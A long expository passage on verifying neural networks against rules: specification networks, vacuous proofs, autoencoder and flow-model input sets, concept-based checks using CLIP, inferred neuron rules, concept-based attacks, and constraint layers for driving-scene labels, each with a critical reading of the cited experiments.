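They write such rules in a notation called the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A rule has a pre-condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a post-condition on the results:

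{x1 = x2}  y1 ← f(x1), y2 ← g(x2)  {y2 = yes → y1 = decelerate}

The rule's layout comes from Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about ordinary programs. If the pre-condition holds and the networks run, the post-condition must hold. Here the pre-condition requires both networks to receive the same image. A rule can also run one network twice, as the rule for local robustness does, on an image and a nearby image.

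To check a rule, the verifier gives each neuron two variables, Y for the weighted sum of its inputs and X for its output. It requires X = ReLU(Y). These constraints for all the neurons of f and g together form one formula that describes both computations. The verifier adds the pre-condition and the opposite of the post-condition, then searches for numbers that satisfy everything at once. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the rule holds. (Theorem 1 in the preprint has this backwards. It makes the rule hold when the negated formula is satisfiable, where it should say unsatisfiable.)

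Suppose an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, the share of the picture that is red. Let f brake when ReLU(x − 0.3) is at least 0.2, and let g output yes when ReLU(x − 0.4) is at least 0.2. A counterexample would need x to be at least 0.6, so that g outputs yes, and below 0.5, so that f does not brake. No number meets both conditions, so the rule holds.

Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle also uses. They extended its input language to several networks and added a record of which variable belongs to which network. The core of the solver needed no substantial changes, because it can process the combined networks as one large formula.

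### The 2022 experiments

They tested the tool on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using ten classes of each, with three rules:

- *Detector:* if g recognises class c, f must answer c.
- *Confidence:* if the image resembles the training data and f answers c, f's confidence must exceed a threshold. Here g judges the resemblance, by a method explained below.
- *Agreement:* f and g, two networks with the same inputs and outputs, must never differ by more than a set amount.

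They ran 2,200 tasks on a laptop, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. They shrank all the traffic signs to 16×16 pixels and the digits for the confidence rule to 14×14 to keep the tasks tractable.

| Rule | Images | Input values | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in g | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Digits | 784 | 30 | 30 | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Detector | Traffic signs | 256 | 36 | 15 | 50 | All proved |
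| Confidence | Digits | 196 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Confidence | Traffic signs | 256 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Agreement | Digits | 784 | 60 | 60 | 50 | Counterexamples |
| Agreement | Traffic signs | 256 | 105 | 105 | 50 | Counterexamples |

The many counterexamples are unsurprising because Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to obey any of the rules. The agreement rule also covers every possible input, including random noise, and two separately trained networks will hardly ever stay within 0.14 of each other on all of them.

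The formula for the confidence rule requires only that f be confident whenever it answers c, so a network that confidently called every 7 a 1 could pass. Xie and colleagues describe a stronger rule, in which f must classify the image "correctly with high confidence".

The 50 proofs for traffic signs are the only positive results. They are odd because the same rule failed on the digits, which are easier to recognise, in every task that finished. The preprint of March 2022 attributes the proofs to the low resolution of the images. The version of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* published that July also suggests that the rule was "vacuously true" because g did not detect the right class. The rule can fail only when g outputs yes, so if g never does, the rule holds whatever f outputs.

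The experiments probably did not include a stop sign either. In the dataset's usual numbering, the first ten classes are speed limits, the end of a speed limit and a no-overtaking sign, and the stop sign is number 14.

### Proofs that hold for no reason

If we raise the threshold of g from 0.2 to 0.7 in the one-number example, g outputs yes only if x is at least 1.1, which is impossible. The verifier then proves the rule for every f, including one that never brakes.

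Training can easily produce such a g, and its accuracy may still be high. If one training picture in ten shows the sign, a detector that always answers no is right 90 per cent of the time.

Verification researchers have known for decades that a proof can be vacuous, meaning that a requirement passes only because its "if" part never comes true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001, who showed how to detect such proofs. Commercial model checkers, which test a requirement against every possible run of a system, now routinely check for this after a successful proof. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does the same for models of physical systems controlled by software. When its model checker reports that an if-then requirement holds, the tool checks whether any run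 satisfies the "if" part, and reports a vacuous result if none does.

The check must cover the post-condition. *VerusEval* (2026), which deals with specifications for ordinary programs, lists two ways to make a result vacuous: a pre-condition that is never true and a post-condition that is always true. In the traffic-sign rule, the pre-condition is simply "true" and the condition on g is inside the post-condition, so a tool that tested only the pre-condition would find nothing wrong.

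For a specification network, the remedy is to also ask the verifier whether there is any image on which g outputs yes. This question is easier than the original because it leaves out f. Xie and colleagues say they "believe" vacuity occurred, but they do not report running this check.

Even a positive answer proves little, since the image the verifier finds could be noise. Engineers also need to know how many real stop signs g detects, which they can learn only by testing g on photographs.

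### How much to trust the second network

If g outputs yes on a red balloon, the rule also requires f to brake for balloons. This makes the rule harder to prove, but it still covers stop signs. If g misses a real stop sign, the proof does not apply to that image. In the one-number example, if snow hides half of a sign and reduces x to 0.45, g outputs no and f does not brake, yet the rule still holds.

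Both networks fail here, which is quite likely if neither was trained on images with snow. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. That makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out, because a sign that is hard to see is hard for both networks. They didn't fully follow this advice in their digit experiments for the detector rule, where f and g had identical hidden layers and the paper names only one set of digits.

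Independence also makes the rule harder to prove. The more f and g differ, the more images there are where g outputs yes and f does something else. Most of these are probably meaningless noise, but a rule about every possible image has to cover them too.

The other proposal is for regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, to issue official specification networks. Suppose a regulator has checked that g detects 9,900 of 10,000 photographed stop signs. A proof that f brakes whenever g outputs yes guarantees that f would brake for at least those 9,900, even if the manufacturer never sees the photographs. The regulator tests one network thoroughly, and every manufacturer can verify its own against it. But a manufacturer that has the official g can also train f to copy it, and f would then make the same mistakes.

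If g is reliable, it would be simpler to install it in the car and brake whenever it outputs yes. The rule would then hold without any proof about f. The car would also brake at g's false alarms, but so would any f that provably obeys the rule. A network small enough for today's verifiers should easily run fast enough on a car's computer.

The agreement rule may therefore be more useful for checking a smaller copy of a network than for defining a stop sign. Engineers often shrink a network to fit a small chip and want to know that the copy behaves like the original. The original cannot run on the chip, so it can only serve as a specification.

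Size is a problem for the detector rule in any case, because the verifier has to analyse both networks together. This pushes engineers towards a small g. In the traffic-sign experiments, g, which defined the right answer, had only 15 hidden neurons, while f had 36. Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but a network good enough to define "stop sign" on real roads would still take up much of their capacity.

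Like the ACAS Xu properties, the detector rule does not explain the network's decisions, since an f that reacts to the pole and ignores the sign might satisfy it. Because g is separate from f, the proof does not show whether f itself represents stop signs. The rules discussed next address that question because they are about concepts inside the model.

### Keeping the search to realistic images

In the confidence rule, g is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on digits, it should rebuild digits well and other images badly. The rule therefore applies only to images that g rebuilds to within a distance ε:

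{true}  y1 ← f(x), y2 ← g(x)  {d(x, y2) ≤ ε → P(x, y1)}

Here P is the property of interest, and d is the largest difference at any pixel. The experiments used values of ε from 0.05 to 0.14. If no image meets the limit, this rule is vacuous too.

To see what the restriction achieves, Xie and colleagues removed it and ran ordinary Marabou on the digit networks. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The two counterexamples they show with the autoencoder look much more like digits. These are more useful, because a developer learns more from a badly written 7 that the network is unsure about than from random noise. But the comparison between the two sets is a judgement by eye from a few pictures, and they give no count or measure of how realistic the counterexamples were.

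The idea assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption can fail completely. Suppose all the normal data are pairs of equal numbers between (1, 1) and (2, 2). An autoencoder can add the two numbers, store the sum, and output half of it twice. It rebuilds (1.5, 1.5) perfectly and turns (1.2, 1.8) into (1.5, 1.5), an error of 0.3 in each number. But it also rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, although that point is far from the data. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has such points at any distance from the data. They also report similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders, both far from the data and in the gaps between groups of normal examples.

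Brightness has a fixed range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the data in this way, but it can still fall in a gap in the data. This problem affects a verifier more than an ordinary anomaly detector because the verifier searches all the inputs that pass the autoencoder's test. If a nonsense image passes and violates the property, a complete verifier may return that image.

This threatens the usefulness of the counterexamples more than the validity of the proofs. If the autoencoder accepts some nonsense images, the proof covers more images than necessary. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the autoencoder reconstructs a real but unusual image badly, the proof leaves that image out without anyone noticing.

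An autoencoder also gives no indication of how large a share of real images the proof covers. Neider returned to this problem with two other researchers. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, replaced the autoencoder with a flow model, a network that turns random numbers into images and can also run backwards. (The use of a generative model in a specification was not new. Nathanaël Fijalkow, in *Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (2019), had proposed one for stating robustness over a large and representative set of examples.)

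A typical step in their flow model splits a list of numbers into two halves. It keeps the first half and adds to the second half values that a small ReLU network computes from the first. Subtracting the same values reverses the step. The step doesn't change volumes, so the more likely random numbers become the more likely images. In the simplest case, the likely random numbers z1, z2, … are those for which |z1| + |z2| + … is below a limit r. A verifier can handle that condition easily, and engineers can choose r so that the resulting set contains, say, 90 per cent of a test set.

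The remaining 10 per cent are the images to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For a car, these might include a stop sign half covered in snow, so a proof about typical images can omit the cases that matter most for safety.

In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues test how well the flow model has learned the data. For images of the digit zero, the share of real images inside each limit closely matched the intended share. But the model clearly failed another test, which checked whether real images spread evenly in all directions around the centre. They conclude that the likely set probably contains some unrealistic images as well as the real ones. As with the autoencoder, this makes a property harder to prove but doesn't invalidate a proof.

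They then tried to prove robustness for all likely zeros at once, where the usual method checks one test image at a time. The specification runs the flow model once and the classifier twice:

{z is likely}  x ← F(z), y ← c(x), y′ ← c(x′)  {d(x, x′) ≤ ε → y and y′ give the same class}

The likely images form one connected set, so if the class never changes between neighbours, they all have the same class. Proving this rule therefore shows that the classifier gives every likely zero the same label, but not that the label is "zero". For a flow model trained on all ten digits together, the rule can hold only if the classifier gives them all the same label.

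Marabou proved the property for changes of up to 0.001 in 3.7 seconds, about as long as it took to check 170 images individually. For changes of up to 0.1, it found a counterexample. The proof covered less than 1 per cent of the intended set of likely zeros, because Abu Zaid and colleagues restricted the search to a small box after Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query. The classifier had only two layers and was 91 per cent accurate.

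Larger input sets had already slowed verification in the 2024 version. Abu Zaid and colleagues joined the flow model and the classifier into a single network, because their verifiers accepted only one network. As they enlarged the set of inputs, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a property that ERAN, a verifier that only computes bounds, proved within 20 milliseconds.

Tools are still part of the obstacle. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised the standard query format for allowing only one network at a time. The format's new version allows more than one, but verifiers must also support the queries written in it. In the 2026 experiments, Abu Zaid and colleagues could not use α,β-CROWN, the winner of this year's competition, for the proof about all likely zeros, because it did not support that type of specification.

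## Checking image classifiers against rules about concepts

A proof that uses a specification network leaves open whether the car's own network has any notion of a stop sign. It may well have one. A network that learns to classify trucks probably computes something like "has wheels" on the way to its answer. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, look for such concepts inside the classifier and write the specification in terms of them. One of their rules is

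predict(truck) ⇒ metallic > hairy.

A rule about concepts can require, for example, that whenever a classifier labels an image "truck", its internal representation of the image is closer to "metallic" than to "hairy". Mangal and colleagues describe such rules as formal explanations, because a classifier that satisfies them labels images "truck" for something like the right reasons. A solver can check these rules like any other specification.

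### Finding "metallic" in a list of numbers

The classifier is a ResNet18, a common 18-layer design, fine-tuned on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. It labels 96.73 per cent of the test photographs correctly. All the layers except the last form an encoder, which turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. The last layer, the head, computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

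Mangal and colleagues represent concept words using CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that their outputs for a matching image and caption point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the two outputs therefore measures how well an image and a caption match. To find the direction for "metallic" without labeling any images, they put the word into dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", ran CLIP's text encoder on each, and averaged the results.

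These directions belong to CLIP's space, and the ResNet's 512 numbers mean something else. The team therefore learned a map from one to the other,

z = Mw + d,

where w is the ResNet's list for a photograph and z should be close to CLIP's list for the same photograph. They chose M and d to make the average squared error small on the training photographs. On the test photographs the map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers. The strength of a concept in an image is then the cosine between z and the concept's direction.

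The specification language has two basic statements, "the classifier predicts class c" and "concept A is stronger than concept B", which users join with "and", "or" and "not". Because the language compares concepts with each other, users don't have to decide how strong a concept such as "metallic" must be to count as present. To say that an image contains a concept, users require that concept to be stronger than every concept on a list, usually of irrelevant ones.

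The team generated rules from RIVAL10's labels for 18 attributes. They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training photographs had it. The relevant attributes for trucks were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 rules, and the ten classes together give 522. The team attempted proofs only for rules that held on more than 95 per cent of the training photographs.

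### The question for the solver

Once the rule refers only to w, the solver can ignore both encoders, which contain almost all the computation. It needs only the ResNet's head, the map and the concept directions. To check the rule about trucks, it looks for a list w such that

- each of the 512 numbers lies within a given range,
- the head scores "truck" at least as high as each of the other nine classes,
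- z = Mw + d, and
- z · h > z · m + ε, where h and m are the directions for "hairy" and "metallic", scaled to length 1.

Computing the cosines involves dividing by the length of z, but this length appears on both sides and cancels, so every condition is linear. SCIP, an off-the-shelf optimisation program, finds the largest possible ε in seconds. If this value is positive, the rule fails, and a larger value means a worse failure.

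The outcome depends on the ranges in the first condition. Suppose that the encoder produced only two numbers, that the map left them unchanged, and that the head classified an image as a truck when w1 ≥ w2. Let m be (1, 0) and h be (0.6, 0.8). Three truck photographs give (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 2), all more metallic than hairy. The smallest box around these points lets w1 run from 3 to 5 and w2 from 1 to 2, so it includes the corner (3, 2). The head also classifies this corner as a truck, but "metallic" scores 3 there and "hairy" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. The rule therefore fails with ε = 0.4 at a point that came from no photograph. If the encoder produced 512 numbers, the box would have 2^512 corners.

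Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box. The widest enclosed the lists of all photographs that the ResNet assigned to a class. A narrower one left out the photographs that the ResNet had misclassified. For the narrowest kind, they grouped photographs that activated the network's neurons in a similar way and drew a separate box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

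### Which rules held

Very few rules held across a region of appreciable size. Mangal and colleagues report how badly each rule failed, but not the number of proofs. For trucks in the two larger kinds of box, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" failed by a large margin. Leaving out misclassified photographs reduced the violation of every rule, and using the small boxes reduced it further. All the rules held in 3 of the 21 small boxes, but each of those three contained only one list of numbers. Mangal and colleagues compare their results to local robustness, since the properties hold "only in small regions".

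The team also applied the method to CLIP as a classifier, which needs no map and is 98.79 per cent accurate on RIVAL10. They checked 37 rules for trucks and 32 for cars. Every rule had a counterexample, even when each number could vary by only a quarter of its standard deviation around the class average. When the range grew to two standard deviations, the typical violation rose from about 0.3 to about 6.

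Mangal and colleagues found that noise in the boxes was the most common explanation for failures, and the geometry makes such failures almost unavoidable. The head's answer depends on nine differences between scores, so in a space of 512 dimensions, w can move in 503 independent directions without changing any of them. If "metallic" minus "hairy" changes at all along one of these directions, moving w far enough makes the image "hairy" while the answer stays "truck". Only the edges of the box limit how far w can move, so a wide box nearly always contains a counterexample.

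A counterexample here is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any photograph. For CLIP, the team fed class averages to an image generator and got recognisable cars, but this tests the centre of the box, whereas the violations lie towards its edges. As with the autoencoder, inputs that no real image produces make the counterexamples less useful but would not invalidate a proof.

### Inferring rules from the neurons

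Two of the same researchers, Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu, developed the grouping method for the small boxes in earlier work. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents it as a public tool. The tool infers rules from the network, of the form "if these neurons have these values, the output has this property", whereas Mangal and colleagues start with a rule that people would expect to hold and check whether the network satisfies it.

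The tool runs the network on many inputs, records the values of the neurons in one layer, and notes whether each output has the property. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about individual neurons. If all the inputs that follow a path through the tree have the same result, that path becomes a rule. Marabou can then try to prove the rule.

In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rule inferred for the digit 5 applies to the final layer of ten neurons. It requires neuron 5's value to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the others, such as 888.6 for neuron 0 and 2,664 for neuron 9. The rule matched 4,332 training images, or 80.86 per cent of the fives that the network classified correctly. On test images it covered 78.18 per cent, and every image it matched was a correctly classified five. Marabou proved the rule in 15 seconds.

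This result is less impressive than the figures make it look. The layer has one neuron per digit, and the network answers with the digit whose neuron has the highest value, so the rule explains only that the network answers 5 because its score for 5 is high. Most of the proof is also simple. For eight of the nine other digits, the neuron's upper limit is below 2,202.6, so neuron 5 must be higher. Only the comparison with 9 needed Marabou.

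A rule about the 32-neuron layer before it would reveal more. For the digit 2, Prophecy found a pattern that specifies whether each of 15 neurons is on or off. The pattern matched 15.66 per cent of the correctly classified twos in the training set and 18.44 per cent in the test set. Of all the test images it matched, 94.66 per cent were correctly classified twos. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that images with this pattern can't be mistaken for the digits 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

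These proofs also cover fewer images than the rules do. Prophecy gives Marabou the ranges of pixel and neuron values found in the matching training images, so there is no guarantee for an image that satisfies the rule but falls outside those ranges. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the ranges, if necessary to a single training image, for which the proof is bound to succeed. A user therefore needs to know the final ranges as well as whether the proof succeeded.

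Prophecy is attractive because one rule can have several uses. It describes what the network's neurons do when the network gets an answer right, a verifier can check it, and it can serve as a monitor once the network is in use. The monitor compares a new input's neuron values with the inferred rules and marks the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. For image models, running the stored decision tree directly instead of searching a list of rules reduced the time this takes by about 70 per cent on average. A rule about a middle layer can also split a difficult proof in two. To show that inputs of kind A always give outputs of kind B, one can prove that A leads to a certain neuron pattern and that the pattern leads to B. Vehicle similarly separates the network from the patient, but here both parts are inside the network.

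Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, with 263,168 neuron values for each image. They used 497 photographs of trucks and cars, 400 of which CLIP had classified correctly, and inferred rules to predict whether CLIP would be right. The rule for "correct" made no mistakes on training images but was right only 66.99 per cent of the time on test images. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect cases, so a monitor that always answered "correct" would have been right 67.1 per cent of the time. They think the rules "show potential", but on these figures the rules did not generalise to new images. With so many neurons and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find coincidental patterns.

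Prophecy's rules are also hard to interpret because they refer to individual neurons. A condition such as "neuron 31 is off" is exact, but it means nothing to a driver or a regulator. Earlier work with the tool linked neurons to a feature people can name by finding rules that predict the feature instead of a class. This requires images labelled with the feature.

### Attacking the rule instead of the answer

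Proving a rule is hard, but a search for violations can still be useful, because developers can train the network on what it finds. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a short position paper, proposed doing this with concept rules. An ordinary adversarial attack makes small changes to an image until the network's answer flips. Their version, the concept-based property attack, makes small changes until the network violates a rule such as

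red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

To break the rule "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", the attack must keep the network's "red" and "octagonal" outputs on while turning "stop sign" off. To break the rule "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", the attack can leave the classification unchanged and remove the octagon from the network's representation. An ordinary attack does not search for this failure, because the classification is still correct.

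Dankworth and Schwalbe train a probe for each concept, a small linear classifier that detects the concept from a chosen hidden layer while the network's weights stay fixed. Probes need labelled examples, but not many. Dankworth and Schwalbe avoid taking concepts from CLIP because, they argue, its use of language makes concepts ambiguous and it may fail to distinguish terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also point out that Mangal and colleagues read every concept from one late layer, although simple shapes may be clearest in earlier ones.

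They prove that no more outputs count as a success for this attack than for an ordinary one. An output that breaks "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign" must give the wrong class while still marking the image as red and octagonal, so such outputs are a subset of the wrong answers. The theorem only compares numbers of outputs, so it does not establish that the search is faster. They also predict that examples found this way would be especially useful for retraining.

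In the full study, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of network on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They turned the rules into numbers with Gödel logic and attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly shifts the pixels in the most damaging direction. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 77/255, compared with 2/255 or 8/255 in the robustness proofs for photographs described earlier. They then retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

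A test of whether concept rules help against shortcuts used a biased version of the traffic signs, in which each image had a small rectangle with a different colour for each class. A network can learn the rectangles' colours and ignore the signs. The table gives the networks' F1 scores on the original data, averaged over five runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's signs that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The last column is a control that uses an attack to push the image towards obeying the rules.

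| Network trained on biased signs | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Attack that breaks the rules | Attack that satisfies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement over the ordinary attack for most networks. The improvement is at most 0.02, and ResNet-8's scores vary between runs by more than twice that. The two networks that gained most here also gained 0.020 and 0.007 on signs without rectangles, so the benefit may have little to do with shortcuts. Nearly all the recovery also occurs with the ordinary attack and with the control. The comparison doesn't include a network retrained only on clean images,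 which would show how much the attacks contributed.

Retraining on ordinary attacks protected better against ordinary attacks than retraining on rule-breaking ones did. On attacked traffic signs without rectangles, the vision transformer scored zero before retraining, 0.689 after retraining on rule-breaking attacks and 0.866 after retraining on ordinary ones. This test favoured the ordinary method because it used the same kind of attack that the method had trained on.

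The study also tests a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that looks for security flaws in C code. Under the rule used here, code is vulnerable if it combines an unsafe memory operation with, for example, a missing bounds check. The attacks alter programs without affecting what they do, for example by renaming functions or adding comments. In each run, about 27,000 altered programs changed the model's answer and about 2,500 changed whether the rule held, which fits the prediction of a smaller search space. The model was then fine-tuned separately on equal numbers of each type. F1 fell from 0.569 to 0.423 with the ordinary examples, which had changed the model's answer, and rose to 0.587 with the rule-based ones. The rise is smaller than the variation between runs. The drop is clearer, although those runs also varied a great deal.

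### What the concepts refer to

These methods don't prove that the direction named "metallic" tracks metal. A proof shows only how the network's answer relates to certain directions in a vector space, not whether those directions match what is in the scene. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the chosen concept map. They say one can test the map statistically and leave out concepts that CLIP represents poorly, and they expect larger vision-language models to represent more concepts well.

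In their statistical test, Mangal and colleagues measured how often test photographs of each class satisfied the rules for that class. The rates for trucks and cars were consistently high, except on the truck rules about text, and were similar with CLIP alone and with the learned map. But this test can't show whether a direction represents a concept or a class. If the "metallic" direction represented vehicles in general rather than metal, a wooden cart in the truck class would pass as easily as a steel lorry. A better test would use RIVAL10's labels for individual photographs to check whether metallic trucks score higher on "metallic" than other trucks do. Mangal and colleagues count it as an advantage that their test needs no such labels.

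The map's errors are harder to interpret than an R² of 0.786 suggests. CLIP correctly classified one test photograph as a plane, but the ResNet classified it as a ship. When the team passed the ResNet's numbers through the map and classified the result with CLIP's method, the answer was also "ship". The team rightly presents this as evidence that the two spaces are not perfectly aligned. But a tool for examining the ResNet should carry over the ResNet's mistakes, as the map did here, because a map that always reproduced CLIP's classification would hide them.

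To measure their concepts directly, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs, so a probe can't infer the word "STOP" from the octagon around it. Probes for colour and shape were almost perfect, with average F1 scores of at least 0.988 for every network. For symbols, such as "STOP" or the number on a speed limit, the averages ranged from 0.223 for the vision transformer to 0.653 for VGG-16. Their rule for stop signs requires the symbol as well as the colour and shape, so their attacks partly targeted a concept that the probes often got wrong. The probes for the code model were better, scoring between 0.918 and 0.951 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

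Retraining a network can also stop a probe from detecting its concept. Dankworth and colleagues kept the probes fixed while the networks changed, and after retraining with rule-breaking attacks, VGG-16's average score for symbols fell from 0.653 to 0.015. Yet the share of rules it satisfied on the original traffic signs rose from 91.0 to 95.6 per cent. A rule that begins "if the sign is red, octagonal and says STOP" is automatically satisfied when the probe never detects "STOP". Because a network can satisfy rules this way while relying on a shortcut, as they warn, they don't use rule compliance as their main measure of success.

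A guarantee about the representation is part of what an explanation needs, since an explanation should show what the network responds to. Even then, "predict(truck) ⇒ metallic > hairy" would show only that the prediction and the concept ordering occur together, and the head might rely on some other feature that trucks share. A safety condition needs more, because its "if" part has to be true whenever the danger is actually present. Mangal and colleagues' language can express such conditions. Their example requires an image with metal and wheels but no ears to be classified as a truck or a car. But all their reported results are for rules that start from the prediction.

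They also suggest checking the rules while the classifier is running. Each list of numbers would then come from an actual image, so the check would not include points in the box that no real image produces. But there would be no guarantee in advance, and if the direction for "metallic" were wrong, the monitor would flag the wrong images.

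## Traffic rules built into a network's output layer

The rules about metal and hair referred to directions that researchers first had to find inside a classifier. Developers can also train a network to output a separate score for each concept, such as "pedestrian" or "red traffic light". Rules about these concepts then apply directly to the network's outputs, and a final layer can enforce them on every image.

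Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such rules for 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn a box around every road user and traffic light and given each box some of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where, such as "pedestrian", "wait to cross" and "left pavement". Of the rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels. For example, a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Most of the others limit who can do what. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules leave 4,985,868 of them.

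The rules limit how a scene can be described, not how the car drives. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. They kept a rule only if every annotated box obeyed it. Because some annotations were wrong, that test also removed the sound rule that nothing moves both towards the car and away from it at once.

### How often detectors broke the rules

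Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six standard video detectors on the labels alone. A label counts as predicted when its score exceeds a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99 per cent. Every detector sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green.

Many of the violations are probably missing labels rather than contradictions such as a light that is both red and green, which are more alarming. Two of the rules require labels instead of forbidding them: each box must contain an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two. The average prediction also broke about two rules, and the share of violations was highest at the threshold that removes the most labels.

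### One rule as a penalty and as a cap

Suppose a detector scores a traffic light 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. The rule is "not both red and green".

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a constraint loss based on the probability that the rule holds. It treats the red and green scores as independent probabilities, so both labels are true with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The rule holds with probability 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, and the penalty is −ln 0.52, about 0.65. Training reduces the penalty by lowering both scores. The slope for each score is proportional to the other score, so the push on green is about a third stronger than the push on red. The rule alone therefore favours whichever colour the network already scores higher, and if the light is green, only the labelled examples can correct the error.

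The penalty also shrinks before the problem is solved. When both scores are 0.51, the penalty is only 0.30, but both are still above a threshold of 0.5.

Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, in *CCN+*, build the rules into the output layer instead. For this one rule, a layer in the style of CCN+ leaves red at 0.8 and caps green at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is now "red" alone. The two corrected scores can never add up to more than 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5, whatever the image shows and whatever weights the network has. (This simple cap does need a threshold of at least 0.5. At 0.3, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 would both count.)

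The layer handles the labels in a fixed order, and the order can change the answer. If green comes first, it stays at 0.6 and the layer caps red at 0.4. The output is then "green", although the network had given red a higher probability.

With several rules, early choices can also leave a later label with no permitted value. For example, one rule might require braking at a red light while another forbids braking and accelerating together. If the layer has already set "red" and "accelerate" to true, the first rule requires "brake" to be true and the second requires it to be false. Layers of this kind prevent such conflicts by deriving further rules once, before the network runs. Here the derived rule is "not both red and accelerate". The number of derived rules can grow quickly.

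### What penalties and corrections changed on ROAD-R

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried both approaches on their six detectors. They derived penalties from the three fuzzy logics described earlier. For the traffic light above, the product version gives a penalty of 0.48 and the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. They trained the detectors on the ordinary loss plus the sum of the penalties for all 243 rules. None of the penalties significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

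In the hard approach, a solver replaced each forbidden prediction with a permitted one in about a thousandth of a second. The problem is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for the general case, but 41 labels are few enough to handle quickly. After this step, every output satisfied all 243 rules. One version of the correction changed as few labels as possible. Another gave each change a penalty, which was higher for labels the detector usually gets right and for scores with little uncertainty.

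The table shows the effect on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. An object counts as found if the detector's box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Detector | Unmodified | Łukasiewicz penalty | Fewest changes | Cheapest changes | Penalty and cheapest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
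| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The penalty did little for compliance but raised accuracy by about a point on four detectors. The correction ensured compliance and hardly changed accuracy. Correcting with the fewest changes lowered the score every time, and the traffic light example helps explain why. Deleting "red" and deleting "green" each count as one change, so the solver may keep the less likely colour. When the changes are weighted, it deletes "green", the less likely colour, but even then the score rose by at most 0.18.

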